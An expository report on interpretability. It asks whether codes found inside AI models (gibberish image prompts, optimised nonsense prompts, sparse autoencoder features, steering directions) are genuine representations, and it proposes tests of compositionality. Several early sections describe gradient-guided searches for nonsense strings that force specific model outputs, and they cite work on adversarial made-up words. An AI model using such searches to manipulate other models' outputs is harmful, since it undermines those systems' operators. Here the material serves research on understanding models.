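# Compositionality as a Test of Whether a Code Found Inside an AI Model Is a Real Representation

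## Codes found inside AI models, and the question they raise

A whole is compositional if its meaning or effect depends only on its parts and how they are combined. The phrase "brown cow" is compositional, unlike "red herring". Linguists and philosophers apply the idea to sentences, but it can also be used to test what researchers find inside AI models. They keep finding items that look like words or concepts, such as a nonsense string that produces one kind of picture, or a component that becomes active whenever a text mentions a certain bridge. This report calls such an item a *code*, whether or not it represents anything. The test is whether a code makes the same contribution when it is combined with other codes in new ways. If it does, then on this proposal it is a real representation (roughly, an internal state that carries information about something, that the model uses for that information,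 and that can be wrong). If it doesn't, it may be an accident of the setting in which researchers found it.

DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, draws pictures to fit a caption. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022) reports that the caption "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produces pictures of birds. Daras and Dimakis looked for a misspelt word from another language behind it and found none. The string may work as a noun in the generator, much as "bird" does, and add birds to any caption that contains it. Or it may push the generator towards birds when it stands alone, in which case we can't infer what it would do in other captions. Pictures made from the string alone fit both explanations equally well.

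### Tokens, embeddings and activations

Before a chatbot or the caption-processing part of an image generator works on text, software cuts it into *tokens*, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or invented word breaks into several *subword tokens*, which can carry associations. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) noticed that the Latin names of two bird families, Apodidae and Ploceidae, begin with tokens that also occur in the gibberish string. These names may partly explain the birds, though Millière offers this only as a possibility.

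Each token in the vocabulary has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. The embeddings pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer recomputes the list at every position in the text, using the lists at other positions. An *activation* is the list that a layer computes at one position. After the last layer, a language model turns the activation into probabilities for the next token.

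A list of numbers is also a vector, which marks a point in a space with one dimension for each number. One can measure the distance between two such points, add vectors together or stretch them. Daras and Dimakis conjecture that the vector for their string lies close to the vector for "bird". If they are right, the remaining question is whether the two vectors stay close when the string and "bird" appear among other words.

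### Codes that go in as text

Anyone with access to the model can find a gibberish string by asking for a picture with writing in it, copying the garbled writing, and entering it as a caption. Most strings found this way are useless, and the method can't produce one for a chosen subject.

Automatic search removes that limit. *AutoPrompt* (2020) describes an early version for language models, which uses the network's gradients (how fast the output would change with a small change in the input) to estimate which token swaps would most raise the probability of a wanted answer, and tries the promising ones. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used a later version of this method. They fixed a target continuation and a prompt length of ten tokens. In each round the program shortlisted 256 tokens for every position, drew 256 candidate swaps, ran them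 all and kept the best. After at most 50 rounds, they discarded any string that failed to reproduce the target exactly. The resulting string, called an *autoprompt*, usually looks like nonsense to people. One of theirs starts "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics" and makes the open language model Pythia-6.9B continue with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing."

A search of this kind can only pick among existing tokens, but researchers can also add new ones. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only that word's embedding, with the rest of the model frozen. For a word meaning "single-sentence", the training data consisted of ordinary questions, each with a request for an answer that fits the new word, followed by one-sentence answers.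 The result is a *trained new word*, which the paper calls a neologism. Training can move the embedding anywhere in the space, so the word need not resemble any existing one.

### Concepts as directions

Other codes exist only in the model's activations and never appear as text. The methods for finding them rely on the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions. The usual example is from word embeddings, where "queen" minus "king" gives nearly the same vector as "woman" minus "man". This vector seems to be a male-to-female direction, and adding it to "king" lands near "queen". The hypothesis already involves reuse, since the same vector should also work for word pairs that weren't used to find it.

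How well it works depends on the test set. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, got 75% on one set of analogies of this type and less than 30% on a larger one. The survey also distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version holds that every feature a network uses is a direction. That is false, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak version holds that some features are directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature wasn't one of the "some". They prefer claims about one named feature, in one model, at one layer, on one body of data. This seems right, and it applies to codes generally. We learn very little from the claim that a model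 has a direction for formality unless we also know where in the model and on which texts the claim holds.

Networks also appear to store more features than their activations have dimensions. This is called *superposition*, and it forces the features' directions to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, measuring how far the activation reaches along each direction and setting negative readings to zero recovers that feature exactly. When two are active at equal strength, the same procedure returns each at half its strength. When all three are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as for an input that has none of them. Superposition therefore works to the extent that few features are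 active at once.

### Taking activations apart, and adding to them

Written out in the form that Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) give in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, the linear picture of an activation $x$ is

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset, each $d_i$ is a direction, and each $f_i$ is a strength of zero or more. Take a toy activation of two numbers, with $b = (1, 2)$ and a dictionary of three directions: $(1, 0)$ for "bridge", $(0, 1)$ for "French" and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for "formal". A formal text about a bridge might have strengths 4, 0 and 5:

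$$x = (1, 2) + 4\,(1, 0) + 0\,(0, 1) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8) = (8, 6)$$

However, strengths of 7, 4 and 0 also give $(8, 6)$, and on that reading the text is French, about a bridge, and not formal at all. Choosing between the readings requires something other than the sum.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes the strengths from the activation, and its decoder adds up the directions, each multiplied by its strength. The training rule determines which sum the SAE uses by penalising both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total of the strengths. In the toy case, both sums are exact and the totals are 9 and 11, so the penalty favours the sum with the lower total, formal text about a bridge. This preference comes from the penalty and doesn't show whether the language model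 itself divides the activation the same way.

An *SAE feature* is one direction in the dictionary together with its strength on a given input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% unexplained. One feature responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text.

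Features come without names, and there are millions of them, so researchers usually have another language model name them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain the basic method in *Position*, a paper on the uses of SAEs. Researchers show the naming model some texts on which a feature is strong and some on which it is weak, and ask what the strong ones share. They then measure how well the proposed description predicts the feature's strength on a sample of texts.

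Steering starts from a behaviour that somebody already has in mind. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the method back to single pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", whose activations one subtracts. Later versions average over many pairs. In the recipe that *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) sets out, each pair has the same prompt and two responses, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and the *steering direction* $v$ is the mean difference between their activations at a chosen layer. While the model runs, one then replaces the activation $h$ at that layer:

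$$h \;\leftarrow\; h + a \cdot v$$

A positive $a$ pushes towards the behaviour and a negative $a$ away from it. For the toy activation $(8, 6)$, let $v$ be the "formal" direction and $a = -5$. The result is $(5, 2)$, which is the offset plus 4 times "bridge", so the change removes the "formal" part and leaves the "bridge" part as it was.

Vectors add, but the model's later layers don't necessarily respond to the sum in an equally orderly way. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) makes this point about SAEs. An SAE's decoder simply sums its features, but later computation can make the effects of two features reinforce or suppress each other, so knowing what each does alone is not enough to know what they do together.

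### A dictionary entry or a stored response

A traveller who has memorised the sound of "Where is the station?" in a language she doesn't speak can use it to get directions to the station every time. But she can't ask where the hospital is or say that the station is closed, because she learned the sentence as a single sound and has no word for "station". Someone who knows the individual words can do both, and can use those words in sentences he has never heard.

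Ned Block's imaginary machine "Blockhead" is an extreme version of the traveller. It passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table of inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that language models are not Blockheads, though some of their mechanisms are of that unsophisticated kind. A single code can also be a *lookup artifact*, meaning that it has its effect only in the settings where the model stored it or a researcher found it, and contributes nothing predictable elsewhere. The bird string could be one, and so could a steering direction or an SAE feature with a plausible label.

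The proposed test combines codes whose separate effects are known, in a pairing that was absent when they were learned, found or fitted, and checks the result against a prediction made beforehand. For SAE features, Bolik and colleagues use the example of a yellow shovel. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the phrase "yellow shovel" should keep the features that "shovel" has and add those of "yellow". The equivalent test for the bird string is a caption that puts it next to a verb and another noun. *We Can't Understand AI using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) applies the same standard to new words for machine concepts. A good one can be reused in many contexts and joined with other words, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

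How a code is judged matters because people use labels well beyond the evidence for them. Templeton and colleagues named the Golden Gate Bridge feature from texts in which it was active. When they then forced it to ten times its maximum in conversations where it had been inactive, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The label predicted the model's behavior in a setting that hadn't been used to choose it, which is good evidence for that label. But this is one feature, hand-picked because it was easy to interpret. About 65% of the features in their largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, and the rest still form roughly 70 trillion pairs. Nobody will check every pair, so any explanation or intervention that involves several features relies on them behaving in combination as they did alone.

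Good scores on the usual evaluations offer little protection here. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several of these evaluations. They also rank claims about features on six levels. The lowest is that an activation contains some information about the feature, and the highest is that an account in terms of features predicts cases it was not fitted to. Untried combinations are one example of such cases.

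Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* that a steering direction can score well even when its label is wrong. They used multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour in some situation is taboo, normal or expected, and built steering directions with the options lettered A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. A direction meant to favour "expected" did raise that answer. They then kept the same directions but changed the lettering, so that A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. Averaged over four language models and three pairs of labels, the push towards the old letter was still 3.00 on their scale of log-likelihoods, down from 4.63. The push towards the intended meaning was −0.33, slightly away from that meaning. The push towards the letter was stronger than the push towards the meaning in all five reletterings. When the options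 were marked X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3, the directions favoured whichever marker held the old letter's place in the series. On another set of questions, about whether everyday actions are good or bad, directions built in the same way mostly followed the meaning. Under the original lettering the two effects are identical by construction, so nobody could tell from the first score whether a direction followed the letter or the meaning.

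## What makes an internal state a representation

Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model's activations and label it "plural subject". The activation has a large component in this direction after "The keys to the cabinet", where the next verb should be "are", but not after "The key to the cabinet", where it should be "is". This section uses this invented example throughout to ask whether such a direction represents anything, whether the label is right if it does, and whether it is a concept, which the model can combine with others, such as a code for past tense to get "were".

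These questions can have different answers, though people often treat them as one. A fuel gauge represents the fuel level because it carries information about the tank, the driver relies on it, and it can be wrong. But its reading can't be recombined with anything. By contrast, the steering direction that Gao and colleagues built to favour "expected" made a steady contribution, pushing towards the same letter through five reletterings, but its label was wrong. Composition bears most directly on whether a code is a concept. It bears on the label only if a different label would have led to a different prediction. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, distinguishes vehicles, the states that do the representing, from contents, what those states represent. In those terms, the direction could be a good vehicle with some content other than "plural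 subject".

### Ramsey's challenge and Harding's criteria

Calling a state a representation may explain nothing. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey posed the "job description challenge": a theory of representation must explain what a state does in a system that makes it a representation rather than just another link in a causal chain. A rifle's firing pin moves whenever someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the round, but we learn nothing more about rifles by saying that the pin represents the trigger. Some philosophers respond with structural representations, which are internal maps or models whose parts stand in the same relations to each other as the things they represent. According to Artiga (2024), this notion is meant to pick out processes that we can't easily explain without representations.

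Nicholas Shea asks for less in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). On his account, an internal state must have a relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation, and must take part in internal processes. Both the relation and the processes must serve some task or function. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it bears information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. A firing pin arguably meets the first two criteria, so much depends on how strictly one reads them.

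### Information, and what a probe can read

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) defines information strictly. A signal carries the information that a sentence's subject is plural only if, given the signal, the probability of a plural subject is 1. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, information in this sense can't be false, so if representing were the same as carrying information, nothing could misrepresent. Dretske later argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Learning gives a state this function by making it control behaviour because of what it indicates. The state can then misrepresent, because it can fail to perform its function.

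Work on language models mostly uses a weaker notion, mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half of all subjects are plural, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given subject is singular or plural. If a direction gives the right answer nine times in ten, for singulars and plurals alike, reading it reduces that uncertainty to about 0.47 bits. The direction therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about grammatical number.

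The usual experiment is to train a *probe*, a separate classifier that takes activations as input and predicts the property. If a probe can tell plural from singular subjects in sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about number. This is a weak test, because the text itself would also pass it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that a model's embeddings of a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself, under the mild assumption that the sentence can be recovered from the embeddings. Processing can't add information about the property, and none has been lost if the sentence is recoverable.

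A powerful probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed control tasks to detect this. One assigns every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "keys" might always be 1 and "cabinet" always 0, and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, the language model can't represent them. A probe that learns them about as well as it learns grammatical number is probably memorising words, so its success with number is weak evidence that the model represents it. *Information-Theoretic Probing* rejects limits on the probe's power and recommends the best probe available, on the grounds that learning a task and probing for it don't differ in information-theoretic terms. *DirectProbe* (2021) adds that the choice of classifier alone changes the estimate of how good a representation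 is. The control task seems the better guide here, because we want to know what the language model has made easy to read, not what someone could work out from its activations with enough effort.

### Use, and the trouble with patching

A probe is separate from the model and may detect information in an activation that the model's later layers don't use. In a discussion of representation in language models, Mallory distinguishes the ways a medium can vary from the variations that affect the operations performed on it. A medium can keep gaining new ways to vary without any of them affecting those operations.

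*Activation patching* tests for use. One runs the model on input A and stores an activation, then runs it on input B and puts the stored activation in place of the new one. If "The key to the cabinet" now continues with "are", the patched part matters for the verb. To patch a single direction $v$ of length 1, one changes only how far the activation $h_B$ reaches along it:

$$h_B \;\leftarrow\; h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

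where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the distances that the two activations reach along $v$.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a network with three hidden units to show how this can go wrong. The network copies its input $x$ to the first and third units and leaves the second at 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals $x$, and the first unit has no effect on it. Patching the direction that mixes the first two units equally, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output to 5. The output changes because the patch uses the difference between the runs in the first unit to change the second unit, which is otherwise always 0. This makes the direction appear to carry the input to the output, even though it doesn't in the unpatched network.

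They then found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The task was to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the model should complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model passes on the order of the two names, and had found no significant contribution from layer 8's MLP block, a part of the layer that processes each position separately. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched that block for a direction that would switch the answer when patched. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. They measured the percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong name that each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name is ahead on average.

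| Patched part | Lead removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the next computation multiplies by zero, so removing it should not change the direction's effect. In the residual stream, removing it changed almost nothing, but in the MLP block it eliminated most of the effect. At least 2,304 of the block's 3,072 dimensions are disconnected in this way, so a direction there can have a large disconnected part.

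Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the removal test also rejects good directions. Everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal in the three-unit network, but removing the disconnected part of that unit's direction makes the patch move the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of to 5. They also thought 4.2% of answers was far too few to count as finding anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right and their own patches on another model had reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by arguing that several components may contribute to one signal, so a single component can matter without switching the answer by itself.

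I think Wu and colleagues are right about the removal test, but the top row of the table doesn't depend on it.

A whole-block patch carries over everything the block computed, including the direction in question, and it moved the answer slightly the wrong way. So the block doesn't normally pass on the order of the names, unless two of its parts happen to cancel, which Makelov and colleagues consider implausible. Harding's criterion requires that the system use the information a pattern bears. A patch can show that a direction is able to change the output without showing that the system uses the information the direction bears.

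The difficulty grows if one looks for codes more complicated than directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. With such maps, patches on randomly initialised language models, which had learned nothing, gave the predicted answer 100% of the time on the same kind of name-completion task. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. A successful patch is therefore evidence of use only to the extent that the map behind it is simple, and nobody has a principled rule for how simple it must be.

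### Error, and what the code is for

Suppose the model is given "The key to the cabinets", the direction gives a plural reading, and the model writes "are". If lowering the reading to its usual value for singulars makes the model write "is", then the wrong reading caused the wrong verb. Harding and Shea want misrepresentation to explain failure in this way, just as correct representation explains success.

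But the same result could also mean that the direction tracks whether the most recent noun is plural. In that case, the direction was correct about "cabinets", and the mistake was using it to choose the verb. We can't call a state wrong until we have settled what it represents. "The keys to the cabinet" can distinguish these two explanations, because its subject is plural and its most recent noun is singular. There will always be other candidates, though, and Dretske and Shea would choose among them by asking what learning shaped the state to do.

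Some papers leave misrepresentation off the list of conditions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything, so a list meant for diagnosing representations can omit misrepresentation. That may be right for diagnosis, but the condition is still useful when somebody proposes a label, because they then have to say which inputs would count as mistakes.

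### Good labels for a random network

A network with random weights has no learned task, so on accounts like Shea's and Dretske's its states have no function that they could fail to perform. Methods for finding and labelling codes should ideally find nothing in such a network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the trained version of each model, the version before any training, and versions with re-randomised weights. As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of the embedding each time a token occurred, so that no token had a stable identity.

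The researchers drew 100 features from each sparse autoencoder (SAE) and had a language model describe them. They then marked tokens in new examples and asked a language model which marks fitted the description. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and this gap narrowed as model size increased.

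In the random versions of the model, features were mostly active on one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas the trained model's features spread over more tokens in later layers. One feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, simulators or Asics shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe, and a random network can produce it just by passing on the identity of the token. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score doesn't show that a feature reflects learned computation, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models. A label can predict a feature's activity very well even when the network does nothing with the feature.

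Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but randomized parts of the SAE. In one version, training could move each direction only a limited distance from its random start (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak. The limit still allows substantial movement, since a direction can meet it and have a component of 0.6 times its length at right angles to its start. When the directions were frozen at their random starts, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained SAE. Learning the directions therefore helps with editing, but much less than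 one would expect if they had to match the model's own concepts.

Another test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

Better checks exist, at least for images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE features to human annotations. They then edited one attribute of a picture at a time, such as changing a bird's belly from plain to striped, and scored whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. An untrained SAE and random activations scored near zero, while one common metric rated the untrained SAE above the trained ones. Some SAEs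 with larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but responded worse to the edits, so correlation with a label didn't ensure the right response. The equivalent test for the plural direction is to change "key" to "keys" and leave the rest of the sentence alone.

### Fodor's conditions as unit tests

None of these experiments tests whether a code can be part of something larger. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required this of concepts. He held that they are constituents of thoughts and of other concepts, and that a complex concept gets its content from its parts. He also required that concepts act as mental causes and effects, that they apply to things in the world, that many are learned, and that different people can share them. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), Lovering and Pavlick turned most of these conditions into four tests for neural networks.

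One experiment used simple generated pictures in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. A "dax", for instance, is a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges. Linear classifiers predicted the class names and the separate attributes from the activations of five image networks, three of them pretrained on other pictures.

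- **Grounding.** The networks should name pictures by the right visible attributes. They were about 98% correct. When colour matched the class in 99% of the training pictures and then stopped matching, the pretrained networks still got 75%, where guessing gives 5.6%.
- **Types.** A detector for "vertical" trained on some classes should work on classes it has never seen. Accuracy was about 75% when the detector had seen only one class for each layout, shape or outline, and higher when it had seen many.
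- **Modularity.** Deleting the layout from an activation should leave shape and outline readable. It mostly did, with some damage when the detectors had seen few classes.
- **Causation.** After the same deletion, the network should no longer be able to tell apart classes that differ only in layout. All five networks failed, and accuracy on the deleted attribute stayed far above chance.

The test for types already uses held-out combinations, and the networks did reasonably well on it. But it measures what a detector can read, and the causal test suggests that the class names came from somewhere else in the activation. Lovering and Pavlick offer two explanations. The network may hold a separate symbol for "oval and horizontal" beside the symbols for "oval" and "horizontal", and use the combined one to name the picture. Or the deletion may have failed, since their tool removed only the most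 obvious linear trace of an attribute. Removing more traces damaged everything, including the attributes they wanted to keep.

Comparing successive layers didn't decide between these possibilities. The separate attributes became readable before the classes did, as expected if the network builds a class from its parts. Yet the errors for attributes and classes on individual pictures mostly didn't match until the last layer. Lovering and Pavlick hoped that stronger, non-linear tools would resolve the question. A later result from Sutter and colleagues makes that less likely, because a tool with no limit on its complexity can find the desired causal structure even in a random network. Even a clear pass would not have shown how the network handles combinations in which order matters, because the classes tested were plain conjunctions.

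### What a lookup artifact is

A combined symbol for "oval and horizontal" would be a small lookup entry. An exact definition of a lookup artifact involves a code, the effect it is supposed to have, and two sets of settings. The set $S$ contains the settings in which the model stored the code or a researcher found it, and $T$ contains other settings in which the code's label implies that it should work. A setting includes the surrounding text and any other active codes. The code is a lookup artifact, relative to $S$ and $T$, if it produces the effect in $S$, but knowing that it is present and what it did in $S$ doesn't help anyone predict whether the effect occurs in $T$. This covers both codes that do nothing in $T$ and codes that act erratically there. The definition needs $T$ because every code fails somewhere, and the word "bird" shouldn't count as an artifact just because it has no effect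 in a caption made of random characters.

A code that has a separate unit for each memorised sentence opening can meet the conditions of information and use. Imagine a language model with such a code. In text without misspellings, one hidden unit is active only after "The keys to the cabinet", and it raises the score of "are" by 5, enough to decide the verb. The subject in such text is plural whenever the unit is active, so the unit carries that information even by Dretske's strict standard. The model also uses the unit. Switching it off means "are" no longer has the highest score, and patching its activation into a run on "The key to the cabinet" makes the model write "are". The unit can even be wrong, if a misspelt singular opening activates it.

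If we force the unit on in a sentence about yesterday, where the choice is between "was" and "were", it raises the score of "are" and doesn't change the other two scores, so knowing that it is on doesn't help us predict which of the two the model will choose. A concept of plural would have raised the score of "were" relative to "was". For the effect "prefers the plural form of whatever verb the sentence needs", the unit is a lookup artifact, with the memorised opening as $S$ and past-tense sentences as $T$. It may still represent that one opening, but "plural subject" is far too broad a label for it. A model with enough of these units would get the verb right after every opening it had memorised, and probes and patches used only on those openings could give the same results as for a model with a concept of plural.

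## What compositionality means, and when it comes free

The hidden unit that favours "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" is a single lookup entry. A code can consist entirely of such entries and still look compositional until someone tests it on a new combination. Suppose a system has to encode pictures of single objects, each in one of four colours and one of four shapes. It could use 16 unrelated codes, one for each combination, or 8 parts, one for each colour and each shape, with a rule for combining them.

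The *parts code* adds a number for the color (red is 10, blue 20, green 30 and yellow 40) to a number for the shape (circle is 1, square 2, triangle 3 and star 4). The *lookup code* has the same 16 sums in shuffled order. Each cell below gives the parts code first and the lookup code second.

| | Circle | Square | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 11 / 42 | 12 / 23 | 13 / 41 | 14 / 34 |
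| Blue | 21 / 24 | 22 / 21 | 23 / 32 | 24 / 13 |
| Green | 31 / 22 | 32 / 11 | 33 / 14 | 34 / 43 |
| Yellow | 41 / 44 | 42 / 31 | 43 / 33 | 44 / 12 |

Neither code uses a number twice, so both carry full information about colour and shape, and a powerful enough probe could read either one perfectly.

If we hold out the four combinations on the diagonal (red circle, blue square, green triangle and yellow star), someone who has seen the other 12 and guesses that the rule is addition can predict the number for the red circle. They take the number for the red star and add the difference between the green circle and the green star. In the parts code this gives 14 + 31 − 34 = 11, which is right. All six routes of this kind give 11, and the same method gives 22, 33 and 44 for the other three held-out combinations. In the lookup code the same route gives 34 + 22 − 43 = 13, and the six routes give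 answers between 13 and 52, none of which is the true value, 42. From the 12 known entries of the lookup code, we can learn only which numbers are left for the missing four.

For $n$ attributes with $k$ values each, a lookup code needs $k^n$ entries and a parts code needs $n \cdot k$ parts. Here that is only 16 entries against 8 parts, but for five attributes with ten values each it is 100,000 against 50. If the rule is addition, 46 well-chosen combinations in the larger case are enough to predict all the others.

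### The definition, and why one-to-one codes meet it

Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, states the usual definition of compositionality formally. Let $F$ be a way of joining expressions, such as putting a colour word before a shape word, and let $m$ assign meanings to expressions. Then $m$ is compositional for $F$ if there is a function $G$ such that, whenever $F(a,b)$ exists,

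$$m(F(a,b)) = G(m(a), m(b))$$

Inside a model, $m$ gives the code for each input. In the parts code, $m(\text{red}) = 10$, $m(\text{circle}) = 1$ and $G$ is addition, so $m(\text{red circle}) = 11$.

But the lookup code also meets this definition. We can keep 10 for "red" and 1 for "circle", and define $G$ by listing its values: $G(10, 1) = 42$, $G(10, 2) = 23$, and so on through the table. This $G$ is a valid function because a mathematical function only has to give one output for each input. It doesn't have to follow any pattern.

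A code fails the definition only when two expressions have the same meaning but make different contributions to a whole. If a system codes both "red" and "crimson" as 10, but codes a red circle as 11 and a crimson circle as 57, then $G(10, 1)$ would have to equal both 11 and 57. This can't happen when no two expressions share a meaning, so Westerståhl concludes that every one-to-one assignment of meanings is compositional. Pagin and Westerståhl point out in *Compositionality* that the opposite extreme also passes, because if every expression means the same thing, $G$ can always return that meaning.

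This is a serious problem for anyone testing neural networks. *Information-Theoretic Probing* assumed that one can recover a sentence from a model's embeddings of it. On that assumption, different sentences never have the same embeddings, so the model is compositional by definition, however it handles new combinations.

The definition also allows some odd rules. Pelletier, in *Semantic Compositionality*, describes one that gives "My house is large" its normal meaning but makes "My house is yellow" mean that my turtle is yellow. Requiring $G$ to be easy to compute would not exclude all such rules, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) shows. The example is a version of English in which the meanings of "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar was murdered on the ides of March" are exchanged. This language is about as easy to compute as English and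 still satisfies the definition, but intuitively the words no longer determine what those two sentences mean.

### Zadrozny's theorem

So far a code could at least fail by treating two parts as the same and then combining them differently. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved in 1994 that even such a code has a compositional replacement from which we can read off the original meanings. For any $m$ there is a new assignment $\mu$ with

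$$\mu(s.t) = \mu(s)(\mu(t)) \quad\text{and}\quad \mu(s)(s) = m(s)$$

where $s.t$ is $s$ followed by $t$. The new meaning of each expression is itself a function, and in effect it is a table. It lists the expression's old meaning and the result of joining it to every possible partner. The new meaning of "high", for example, has one entry for "wall", which gives a high wall, and another for "seas", which gives the open sea. In the lookup code the new meaning of "red" would contain the whole red row.

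Westerståhl replies that this solves the problem only trivially. Replacing each meaning $m(a)$ with the pair $\langle a, m(a)\rangle$ also makes the assignment one-to-one, and therefore compositional, but nobody would think this tells us anything about language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the new "meanings" are meanings. Someone could know which table belongs to each expression without knowing what any expression means.

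Lappin and Zadrozny defend the theorem in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*. Semanticists routinely replace simple meanings with functions, so they can't object to that step alone. They also can't object that $\mu$ gives apparent synonyms different meanings, because any compositional assignment must do so when two expressions contribute differently to the meaning of some larger expression. Lappin and Zadrozny also construct a version of $\mu$ that gives the same meaning to expressions that are interchangeable everywhere. Semanticists who want compositionality to require more than this have to add the requirement to its definition.

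That last point seems right, and Westerståhl's reply doesn't really conflict with it. Both sides accept that the bare definition needs further constraints to be useful. For codes in AI models, the existence of $\mu$ doesn't help us predict held-out combinations, because a table for "red" has no entry for a partner that nobody has tried yet.

Zadrozny's own remedy is to restrict which functions can serve as the rule. For example, if we split the numeral 523 into 52 and 3, its value is 10 × 52 + 3, and the same rule works for every numeral. If we split it into 5 and 23, its value is 100 × 5 + 23, but 57 split the same way is 10 × 5 + 7. The weight of the first digit depends on how many digits follow, and Zadrozny proved that no polynomial in the two values gives the right answer for every numeral. Without such a restriction, his theorem supplies a compositional replacement for either way of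 splitting. If we allow only polynomials of degree 1, three examples are enough to determine the rule for the first way of splitting, and we can then test that rule on every other numeral.

### Additivity, systematicity and productivity

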